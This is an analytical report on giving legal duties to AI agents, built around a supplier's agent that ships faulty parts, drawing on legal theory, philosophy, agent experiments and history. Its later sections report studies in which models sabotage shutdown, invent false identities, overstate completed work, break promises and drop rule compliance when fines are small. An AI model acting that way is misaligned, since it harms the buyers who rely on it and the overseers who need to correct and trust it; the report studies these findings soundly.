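*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in October 2025, divides the bundle further than Kurki does. It models personhood on property, which the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom showed in 1992 that communities often split into separate rights. A farmer may, for example, have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. The paper proposes splitting personhood in the same way, giving each kind of AI agent whichever obligations prove useful in its setting.

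On this account, the status of person contains responsibilities, which are the entity's obligations to others, and rights, which are other people's obligations to it. An entity is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to regard it as having certain rights and responsibilities. The community determines what is appropriate, and so confers the status, through its habits of punishing or blaming certain entities for certain things. Statutes and court rulings create legal persons, while unwritten norms, which people learn by watching others, create moral persons.

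The bundle also needs an address, meaning a stable way to identify the entity, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. People have bodies, names and identity documents. Companies have a register entry, a headquarters and someone who accepts legal papers. An AI agent could also have a register entry, or a cryptographic key.

Because a status's rights and duties are separable, a community could choose what Leibo and colleagues call "sanctionability without suffrage". A court could seize an agent's operating funds, much as courts have long seized ships, even though the agent has no vote and nobody has established that it is conscious. One of their sample bundles, the Chartered Autonomous Entity, has rights to exist indefinitely, own property and make contracts. In return, it must keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. A temporary version has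 no right to exist indefinitely and must delete itself under specified conditions. Neither list mentions a duty to compensate the victims of ordinary harm, though the buyer of the bad parts would look for that duty first. Perhaps it comes with the right to make contracts.

Kurki holds that an entity can have claims against others only if it matters in its own right or administers a project that people have set up, whatever a legislature declares. Leibo and colleagues see no such limit and point to rivers that are already legal persons. The disagreement matters less for duties than for rights, since Kurki accepts that a goal-directed AI that matters to nobody could still have legal duties.

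### Can usefulness show that anyone owes anything?

Critics of the pragmatic approach can object that the advantages of treating an AI agent as a debtor may explain why people want it to owe something, but can't show that it does. The injured buyer would also benefit if the supplier's wealthy landlord owed the $5 million, but the landlord doesn't owe it.

Leibo and colleagues reply by asking what practical difference the missing fact would make. They imagine a dead woman whose will names an AI, trained on her diaries and messages, as her executor. Her family needs to know whether it is faithful to her values, consistent, hard to manipulate and competent with money. Knowing whether it consciously forms intentions would not help them decide. Leibo and colleagues also deny that their view makes all norms equally good, since people can criticise a norm for its consequences or by appeal to other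 norms.

This reply handles the landlord case only if we add that usefulness is a reason for a community to adopt a rule, and the adopted rule determines who owes what. No accepted rule makes landlords pay for their tenants' faulty parts, so the landlord owes nothing, even if the money would be useful. With that addition, the reply succeeds for legal duties, which legislatures often create for practical reasons.

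Collective acceptance is a less convincing basis for moral duties. Leibo and colleagues reject any theory that implies most people are irrational or immoral, but early opponents of slavery believed roughly that about the societies around them. They could often appeal to norms their opponents shared, such as Christian ones, but it seems wrong that their case should have depended on finding such norms.

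A rule can also be useful to some people at the expense of others. A rule that made suppliers' agents the only debtors would benefit suppliers but not buyers. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that power will influence which kinds of personhood emerge and that their framework doesn't resolve such struggles.

### Writing the duty down

Researchers who design systems of interacting software agents have a compact notation for obligations, which grew largely out of the work of the computer scientist Munindar Singh. A commitment has four parts:

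C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. If the buyer pays in advance and the parts are due by 30 June, the supplier's promise is:

C(supplier, buyer, the buyer pays, parts that meet the standard arrive by 30 June)

The commitment then passes through several states:

1. It is created when the agent sends the email. The supplier doesn't have to ship anything yet.
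2. It becomes active when the buyer pays.
3. It is fulfilled if parts that meet the standard arrive by 30 June.
4. It is violated if 30 June passes without them. Bad parts that arrive on 20 June don't violate it yet, because the supplier still has ten days to send good ones.
5. It is cancelled if the debtor withdraws from it. The creditor can also release the debtor.

Software and law are most likely to differ on cancellation. A programmer can easily let the debtor cancel an obligation at any time, but a buyer who has paid has a legal immunity against the seller cancelling. A system that allows such cancellation therefore records something weaker than a contract.

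Changing the debtor changes a single word of the formula. The email, the software and the faulty parts stay the same.

| Debtor | Whom the buyer can sue | What the buyer can collect of the $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent, if the law lets anyone sue it | Nothing, unless it has a fund or insurance |
| The company | The company | At most $100,000 |
| The owner | The owner personally | Whatever the owner has, since limited liability does not cover the owner's own promises |

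The formula doesn't state what follows a violation, but a second commitment can:

C(company, buyer, the agent violates its commitment, the company pays for the loss)

A legislature could give the agent the duty to deliver good parts and the company the duty to pay if the agent fails to do so. The buyer would be no worse off than under ordinary contract law, and a court would have a standard for judging the agent's conduct. Most of the danger in giving duties to agents comes from making them owe both the delivery and the payment.

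The right to an explanation is also missing. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) collects definitions of accountability from several fields, and this right is a common element of them. A buyer can be the creditor of a commitment without having any right to see the agent's logs. If the legislature wants buyers to have that right, it has to create a separate duty.

### Four candidates for the bearer

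So far this report has treated the "agent" as the party that owes an obligation, without defining the word. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how quickly its meaning becomes unclear, using a story about a man who asks an AI to speed up his home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to the man's door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain the name of one agent that approved the route, but nobody can say whose agent it was, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

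In the parts case, a statute could mean at least four things by "the agent":

- The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Thousands of businesses may use the same weights, so the buyer would share a debtor with everyone whom any of those businesses had harmed.
- A running copy, which may exist only for as long as it takes to answer an email. It could be gone before the buyer pays.
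- An account with a memory, such as a name, a mailbox and a set of records. This is roughly what the staff of Andon Market mean by "Luna". The account can outlast the model, but its records can go missing, as Luna's attendance policy did.
- A registered entity, which has an entry in a public register and perhaps assets, whichever software acts for it.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court would have to address the whole operating stack: the model, the running instance, its current variables, its capital and its registration. That makes sense for finding out what went wrong, but it is an awkward way to define the debtor. Some of those components change from second to second, and only the registration can reliably determine whether the stack is still the same one.

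### Copies, updates and replacements

Suppose that the buyer pays on 1 June and the operator changes the software before the parts are due.

| Bearer | The operator copies it | The operator updates it | The operator switches to another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Still one debtor, now in more places | The old weights owe, but nobody runs them | The debtor no longer works for the supplier |
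| Running copy | Unclear which copy owes | The debtor probably ends at the restart | The debtor ends |
| Account with a memory | Two accounts have a record of the same promise | The debt continues if the account does | The debt continues if the new model takes over the account |
| Registered entity | No change | No change | No change |

Unlike a human debtor, an AI agent can be copied, which raises the question of which copy owes the debt. If two accounts both contain a promise to deliver parts, a statute could make the original responsible, but the files may be identical, making the original hard to identify. The statute could instead split the debt between the copies, which would harm the buyer if one had no money. The safest rule for the buyer is that each copy owes the whole debt until one of them pays it, as when two people sign for the same loan. Even under that rule, the buyer could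 collect nothing from copies that have no assets.

Updating an agent raises the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that gradually acquires new weights, instructions and memories, and they find no clear point at which it becomes a different agent. The law must still settle whether an updated agent is the same debtor. Otherwise, an operator who saw on 29 June that the parts would be late could install an update and argue that the debtor no longer existed.

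Under ordinary contract law, a debtor can't transfer its debt to someone else and be released from it without the creditor's consent. If the software itself were the debtor, the supplier would need the buyer's consent to change models. Otherwise, the buyer would lose its debtor without having agreed to it. Kurki considers claims rather than debts, using the example of a foundation that preserves an old manuscript and replaces the AI that runs it every five years. The outgoing AI loses its claims against other people because it held them only as the foundation's administrator. Debts can stay with the foundation in the same way.

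All this favours the registered entity. But an entity with its own assets, debts and changing managers is much like a company, so it is unclear whether the AI agent itself would owe anything.

Arbel and colleagues give the most developed answer. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. They think law needs both, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as a single agent.

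Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and the A-corp would own both, so the AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals. Nobody would need to work out in advance which AIs those are. A-corps that shared control with AIs with different goals would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent with one set of goals, and would take care to avoid having to pay damages.

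Selection of this kind works through failures, and each A-corp that fails may leave buyers unpaid. A manager that expects to be replaced soon may also care little about what the A-corp will owe afterwards, unless it cares about its successor, and the evidence on that is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the added statement might have changed the models' behaviour for some other reason, and concern for an identical copy need not extend to a rival company's model.

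### Proposals for agent identifiers

*Law at the Speed of AI* observes that an AI agent can currently create copies and sub-agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which each acts, whereas a company has to register any subsidiary it sets up. The person who is legally responsible may not know that these copies and sub-agents exist.

Under Arbel and colleagues' scheme, each A-corp would have a unique identifier, publicly disclosed owners and a secure digital certificate. The managing AI could give its subordinates narrower permissions, for instance to place orders but not to borrow. Nothing done without the certificate would legally count as an act of the A-corp. This protects the A-corp against impostors, but people who deal with it would have to check the certificate before paying. If the email that promised good parts lacked a valid one, the buyer would have no claim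 against the A-corp.

Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of registration. An individualist registrar would give each agent a permanent identifier after checking the operator's identity documents and the agent's code, and might require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. A relational registrar would ask who supervises the agent, which organisation it belongs to and which agent created it. New agents would inherit their creators' reputations, which would make it harder for an agent to escape a penalty by copying itself under a new name. In both designs, the few companies that provide the underlying models could refuse to serve agents without valid credentials.

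The relational design would have helped when Skyfall AI's two agents kept passing a website update back and forth, because the register would have listed a supervisor. The individualist design makes it simpler to tell a buyer which party owes the parts. The fingerprint it uses to check code is good evidence of which software acted on a given day, but the fingerprint changes with every update, so it should not also be used to identify the debtor.

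Either register would also have to withstand deception by AI agents, because a model has already invented false identities in a test. Leibo and colleagues want credentials to be non-transferable, partly so that poor people don't sell their identities to the agents.

### How a badly drawn bundle shows itself

Some statuses include duties that nobody can enforce. To keep an artificial trustee out of court, Solum suggested, among other options, ending the trust automatically if anyone sued, but he concedes in a footnote that the beneficiaries could then never enforce their rights. The Chartered Autonomous Entity's duty to avoid systemic harm has a similar weakness, because it isn't clear who the creditor is, meaning the party to whom the duty is owed. When such a duty is written in the commitment notation, the second place in the formula, which names the creditor, stays empty. The legislature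 has to choose whether to fill it with a regulator, an injured buyer or the public prosecutor.

Other bundles give an agent rights without requiring it to hold assets to compensate people it harms by misusing those rights. Suppose the law lets the supplier's agent own property, make contracts and sue, but sets no minimum capital and lets the agent transfer its money to the owner each evening. The agent could sue a customer over an unpaid $50,000 invoice and win. But if the buyer who lost $5 million sued the agent and won, the agent would have no money in its account to pay the damages.

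Rights can also outlast the purpose for which people granted them. Kurki imagines a property tycoon who sets up a company, AI Inc., to promote business in one district, and leaves an AI in permanent control with no shareholders. Elisabeth owes the company $5,000 under a contract. If a programming error makes the AI pursue a harmful purpose, she still owes the money, because a contractual duty has to be owed to someone and there is no one else she could owe it to. Kurki accepts that result as a matter of law, but thinks a legal system that let such an AI keep the protections of personhood would probably be making a moral error.

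## Whether an AI agent can follow a duty because it is a duty

A registered entity can owe buyers good parts regardless of what software runs it. But most buyers would rather have good parts than a strong legal claim against the supplier, so it also matters whether the duty affects what the agent ships.

Immanuel Kant distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty, which means doing something because it is a duty. His shopkeeper, who charges everyone the same fair price because cheating would be bad for business, acts only in accordance with duty. Fourie uses the distinction to separate law, which is about what people do, from morality, which is also about why they do it. An agent's reason for acting matters once circumstances change, even if a buyer who receives good parts may not care why the agent sent them. A shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business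 might cheat a customer who is leaving town for good. Similarly, an agent that checks certificates only because its past orders all included a check might skip the check when an order arrives in an unusual form.

### Four abilities

For a duty to guide an agent, the agent needs at least these abilities:

1. It can represent the duty. When the agent decides what to ship, something in it has to stand for what the buyer is owed. Luna's attendance policy had no effect while Luna had lost track of it.
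2. It can tell the duty apart from a preference. The owner can drop a preference for cheap parts at any time, but only the buyer can release the supplier from its promise.
3. It can act on the duty against an incentive, such as saving $20,000 by skipping a check.
4. It can respond when someone invokes the duty. If the buyer writes, "You promised parts that meet the standard," the agent should look again, and then correct the order or explain it. Cranefield and Oren note that an agent may have to decide beforehand what information to keep in case someone asks for an account.

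The list doesn't mention consciousness or feelings. Some philosophers think that without them an agent could only appear to have these abilities.

### Objections from understanding, feeling and history

In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding. The supplier's agent can write "we owe you parts that meet the standard", but on this view the sentence means something only to the people who read it, and the agent would not represent the duty at all.

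A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this. The buyer can largely ignore the dispute, because the thought experiment assumes that the room gives the right answers. If the agent's symbols reliably control what it ships, the buyer gets the same parts whether or not the agent understands those symbols. Searle's argument matters more for whether it makes sense to blame the agent.

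Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that what algorithms lack is feeling. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a moral person but feels nothing. It can do good and harm, but so can the weather. Suppose a woman asks the zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason she gave. Her argument is roughly as follows:

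1. A moral agent is responsible for what it does, and so must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
3. A being that feels nothing values nothing. At most, it has a list of items with weights attached.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

A functionalist would object that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that attributing agency to algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape responsibility. That may be a good reason not to call algorithms agents, but it isn't evidence about what algorithms can do. She also replies that instructions are only proxies for moral reasons, and proxies fail in cases nobody foresaw. A machine instructed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children until someone added an exception.

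Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. This is a prediction about behaviour, and AI has changed since then. Agents that run on language models often change a decision when a user gives them a reason in ordinary words, sometimes too readily. It remains open whether they treat what the user says as a reason.

Her requirement also seems more plausible for some duties than for others. Understanding why it is wrong to injure a machine operator may take some experience of pain, but understanding a delivery date doesn't seem to. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths can keep contracts, and courts hold them to the contracts they sign. So feeling could be necessary for moral agency but not for following a legal duty.

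In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that these robots still would not be morally responsible, because of how the robots got their values.

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of doing so. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, though their minds are alike in every relevant respect. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots resemble Beth. Without a built-in objective, such as a reward to maximise, a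 robot would do nothing, not even learn. Other agents chose the objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it.

Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering an agent is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. Even if they are right, their argument is about whether the agent is responsible for what it does, not whether a duty can guide it. After being brainwashed, Beth can still remember that she promised to mark some essays by Friday, and mark them because she promised.

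### The comparison with companies

Most people accept that companies have duties, even though companies feel nothing. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) asks whether machines could be morally responsible if companies, which also aren't human, can be.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of such groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As Fourie summarises List's definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. The definition does not specify what the agent is made of.

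A simple vote shows how a company can have views of its own. Suppose three directors must decide whether to ship a batch of parts. Company policy is to ship if the certificate is genuine and the batch passed its test, and otherwise not to.

| | Is the certificate genuine? | Did the batch pass? | Should we ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
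| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on every question, it accepts that both conditions hold but refuses to ship, which contradicts its own policy. To be consistent, it has to overrule the majority on at least one question. For example, it could let the directors vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from the result. It would then ship the batch, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

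List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options in the light of evidence about right and wrong, and controls which option it takes. They do not require it to have feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively extends the view to AI systems, which might qualify as responsible under certain conditions, as companies do. The supplier's agent faces a significant choice when a certificate looks doubtful, and it has control because nobody reviews its orders, but whether it can judge what it ought to do is uncertain. Da Silva's *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022) reports, and disputes, List's requirement that autonomous AI be permitted in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement has transferred the liability to someone.

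Critics reply that companies act through people who do understand and feel. Fourie cites the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a company's acts always originate in its members and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Hakli and Mäkelä add that the members choose the company's purpose and its decision procedure, including one that overrules them, and stay in control of their own part in what it does. In the example, every director knows what a forged certificate is, and the employee who loads the lorry can refuse.

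This seems right, so the comparison with companies shows only that something can have a duty without feeling anything. It doesn't show that a duty can guide conduct when nobody involved understands it, because in an ordinary company somebody does. At the parts supplier, no human reads the emails, so the agent itself would have to understand the duty.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that their argument about groups doesn't fully carry over to robots, which can act without continuous human control. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible as members of a group with humans either.

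### Conventions among agents

Experiments can test the four abilities, though they can't determine whether an agent understands or feels anything. Researchers have studied whether agents follow shared rules, keep promises, and obey rules that put them at a disadvantage.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five rounds and was told to maximise its points, but it was not told that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter.

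Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had settled on one of two letters and added "committed" agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with humans, the threshold was about 25%.

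A buyer should not rely on a convention that fragile. If agents across the parts trade had settled into checking certificates, a few that never checked might end the practice. The agents in the game also had no reason to think they owed each other a particular letter. They used it because matching earned points.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests for whether a shared pattern of behaviour is a norm:

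1. Does behaviour across the group become more alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear if members can no longer reward or punish each other? Animals that all drink from the only pool in a dry landscape fail this test, because they would drink there anyway.
3. Can similar groups settle on different patterns, as countries do when they choose which side of the road to drive on?

By these criteria, the letters in the naming game are a norm, though Anagnou and Salge note that the experimenters created the stake by awarding points. They also report a follow-up by Flint and colleagues in which groups above a certain size always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the choice of word reflects preferences from the models' training, amplified by interaction, so it fails the third test. Passing all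 three tests would still not show that an agent acts from duty, because they exclude motives by design.

Agents can also come to treat each other's expectations as binding without such a points system. According to *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026), agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation treated roles and conventions among themselves as binding.

### Telling a rule from a habit

To follow a norm, a newcomer has to work out which of people's behaviors are compulsory. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a group of agents that discussed difficult exam questions. The group shared its reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise the others replied, "No response."

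Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when they ran on a Claude Sonnet model. They did better with an added component for inferring norms. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule. A further experiment limited answers to 200 words, so copying one of the quirks, writing a sonnet before answering, left less room for the answer itself. The newcomers got worse at both answering the questions and following the rule, rather than dropping the quirks and keeping the rule. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

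An agent that learned the parts business from old emails might have the same difficulty. If a careful employee always checked the certificate and always signed off with a joke, the agent might keep both habits, or drop both when it had to save time. This matters more for unwritten trade customs than for statutory duties, because the operator can put a statute's text in the agent's instructions.

### Promises

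Some promises fail because the agent was never able to keep them. An agent with no memory between conversations, for example, cannot keep a promise to follow up next week. *Empty Commitments* (2026) varies an agent's tools and memory and measures whether the agent correctly identifies which of them are available. The paper also cites other work from 2026 in which agents agreed to instructions and then broke them, overstated how much they had completed, or wrote reports that differed from the logs of what they had done.

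Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises that the agent could keep. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six games. In one of them, each of three players has five tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If all three promise five tokens and keep their promises, each ends up with 7.5. A player who secretly contributes nothing keeps five tokens and receives another five from the pool. The gain from breaking the promise is

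Γ = best payoff from deviating − payoff from keeping the promise = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5,

if the others keep theirs. They end up with five each, and the group's total falls from 22.5 to 20.

On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so about 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and about 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense, as in the token game. Another model read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, the explanations usually showed little sign that the model knew it was breaking a promise.

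The experiment may make the models look less trustworthy than they are, because the prompt told them to maximise their payout and the researchers assigned the promises. Each model read that it had "publicly announced" some action. A person who learned that someone else had announced a promise in their name might reasonably feel free to ignore it. But the supplier's agent may be in a similar position. If the operator updates the software after the sale, the new version reads about the promise in an old email, and the buyer still needs it to keep the promise.

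### Rules that cost money

The most informative experiment for the parts case is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down, and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest option cost $2,800, but the cheapest with an environmental certificate cost $5,200, so obeying a rule that required the certificate cost an extra $2,400.

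When the prompt simply stated that a state regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. This is good evidence that models can represent a rule and act on it despite some disadvantage.

The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equals the amount saved by breaking the rule, so breaking it is profitable on average unless an audit is certain. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. Some of the smaller drops in other models could be due to chance, because there were only 25 trials per condition.

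People sometimes react to fines in the same way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Gemini and Gemma seem to have treated the regulation as a duty until they learned the penalty for breaking it. The supplier's agent could likewise stop treating its obligation as a duty if it read, for instance, that buyers rarely sue.

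Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, but this headline result is harder to interpret because it includes responses to prompts that presented the regulation only as information or stated it wasn't mandatory. A model that chose an uncertified supplier after reading that it was free to do so did not break any duty.

The models complied least often when they faced a deadline. Certified suppliers took at least seven days to deliver, while the others took two or three, so following the regulation conflicted with filling an urgent order quickly. When an employee said that the order was urgent, the prompt presented the regulation as information and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what users asked fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

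The models did better at responding when someone invoked a duty. When an employee asked the assistant to double-check a choice that broke the rule, it often switched to a certified supplier, but it kept choices that followed the rule at least 80% of the time. The models also usually knew about the rule. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and still recommended the uncertified supplier. In this experiment, the usual problem was the third ability, acting on a duty against an incentive.

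The studies of promises and purchasing didn't test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may do much better or fail in different ways.

### Threats

A threatened sanction can change what agents do, though not always in the intended direction. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing colleagues argue for the other option. The models were more likely to conform when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when their vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models showed this social conformity. In the purchasing experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast went from 8% compliance to 92% after reading that another company had been fined.

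In another study, by Masumori and Ikegami, which Anagnou and Salge describe, agents read that they would die if their energy ran out. Many then abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone, and compliance fell to 33% in GPT-4o and several other models. Similarly, if a legislature threatened to shut down an agent for shipping bad parts, the agent might hide them to avoid being shut down.

Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may respond to a sanction only in words. If harsher sanctions lead the agent to write longer apologies but do not change its shipments, the sanctions do not affect anything it acts to protect.

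### A result that would separate duty from conformity

Most of these experiments ask whether an agent does the right thing under pressure. That can't show why it does it. An agent might check certificates out of habit, because claims are expensive, or because it owes the buyer the check. The three explanations predict different reactions when only one circumstance changes:

| Change | Habit | Avoiding cost | Duty |
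|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer can no longer sue, but the promise stands | Keeps checking | Stops | Keeps checking |
| The buyer releases the supplier from the promise | Keeps checking | Stops | Stops, unless it owes someone else the check |
| The buyer and supplier agree on a new standard | Applies the old one | Applies the new one if claims are expensive | Applies the new one |

If an agent kept checking after enforcement disappeared but stopped when the buyer released it, that would be good evidence that it was following the duty because it was a duty. Habit would explain only why it kept checking, and the burden of checking would explain only why it stopped. The agent would also have to behave this way with unfamiliar duties, since training might have taught it how to treat familiar ones, and when it had no sign that it was being tested. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying logs from working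 systems with one feature changed, which could make the test harder for the agent to detect.

The purchasing experiment doesn't show whether the models acted from duty, from habit or to avoid a fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always chose a certified supplier when the prompt commanded it, with or without a small fine. They also always did so when the prompt said certification wasn't mandatory. That may have been habit, or they may have been avoiding the cost, since the same prompt mentioned a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. It would be more revealing to compare a prompt that requires certification with one that makes it optional, with no fine in either.

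Searle and Véliz would not accept even a perfect score as proof that the agent understood its duty, since the man in Searle's Chinese room and Véliz's moral zombie would also pass. For a buyer, it is enough that an agent with this pattern would be more likely to keep a promise in circumstances nobody had planned for. A legislature could require such a test before it registers an agent as a manager. It could also require a new test whenever the operator changes the model, because the twelve models in the purchasing experiment reacted so differently to the same rule.

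## How ships, companies, idols and rivers were made to answer for harm

A legislature that tested AI agents before giving them duties would be stricter with them than earlier lawmakers were with most non-human defendants. In England, coroners' juries imposed penalties on guns and locomotives that had killed people. American courts have heard accusations of piracy against ships, and in India an idol can sue and be sued. No gun, ship or idol can keep a promise, so any success these arrangements had must have had other causes. The cases can be compared by what people accepted, which duties followed, who acted for the entity, whose money was used to pay, and how the arrangement failed or ended.

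### Objects that caused a death

For centuries, when an object or animal killed someone in England, a coroner's jury could declare it a deodand, a gift to God. The Crown then took it or its value. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, a speaker told the House of Lords in 1845 that the money had originally paid for masses to hasten the victim's soul through purgatory. A bell that fell from a steeple and killed someone was exempt, because the church had consecrated it.

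When an object was declared a deodand, the duty fell entirely on its owner, who had to give it up or pay. The victim's family had no right to the money. Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020) describes the case of John Nelson, who died in December 1843 when his fowling gun exploded in his face. The jury set a deodand of ten shillings on the gun. Nelson owned it, so the penalty presumably came out of his estate.

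Once there were railways, juries put deodands to more sensible use, setting them as high as £2,000 on a locomotive to penalise the company for negligence. The companies often appealed, and some won on technicalities. According to Hansard, the speaker who gave the Crown's consent to abolishing deodands in the Commons in 1846 said the Court of Queen's Bench had quashed them in almost every case that reached it.

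Lord Denman called the law of deodands barbarous and absurd in a debate that Hansard dates to May 1846, but he also said it was the only security against deaths from reckless conduct. A claim for negligence then ended when the injured person died. When Parliament abolished deodands that year, it therefore passed a second Act that let relatives claim damages from whoever had caused the death. The abolition took effect on 1 September 1846, according to the text preserved in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*.

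Bereaved families were much better off with a claim against a careless company than under the older law of deodand, which made a locomotive that killed someone forfeit to God, and in practice to the Crown. A law that let the state confiscate or delete an AI agent after an accident would bring back the older arrangement. It would not compensate the buyer of the bad parts for the broken machines.

### Slaves who ran businesses

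Roman law treated slaves as property, a grave injustice to human beings, while relying on them to run shops, captain ships and make contracts. Their legal position is therefore the closest historical parallel to that of an AI agent in business.

A master could let a slave manage a fund, called a peculium, which in law still belonged to the master. Gaius, in his *Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook of the second century, explains who had to pay the slave's business debts, and *Book IV* of the emperor Justinian's *Institutes* repeats most of the rules four centuries later:

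- If the master had told the slave to make the contract, the master owed the whole debt, because the other party had relied on the master's credit.
- If the master had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship, the master also owed the whole of any debt from that business.
- If the slave traded with the peculium and the master knew, the master and the other creditors shared the trading capital in proportion to their claims.
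- If the slave made the contract without the master's consent, the master owed only as much as the peculium contained, plus anything the slave had spent for the master's benefit.

Suppose a slave borrowed ten gold coins from Titius without the master's consent, paid five to the master's creditor and spent the rest elsewhere. The master owed Titius five coins in any event, and the other five only if the peculium could cover them.

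When the master's liability was limited to the peculium, he could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. For example, if a fund holds $100,000 and owes $60,000 to the owner and $90,000 to a buyer, the deduction leaves the buyer $40,000. If the owner instead has to share the fund in proportion to the debts, the buyer gets 90/150 of it, or $60,000. A legislature that requires AI agents to hold a fund would have to choose between these two rules for the owner's claims.

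The peculium cap, which may appeal to anyone who wants to limit what an owner owes for an AI agent, did not apply when a master had put the slave in charge of a business, as the parts supplier has done with its agent. With no company to shield them, whoever appointed the agent would owe the buyer the whole $5 million. In this respect Roman law was harder on owners than modern company law is.

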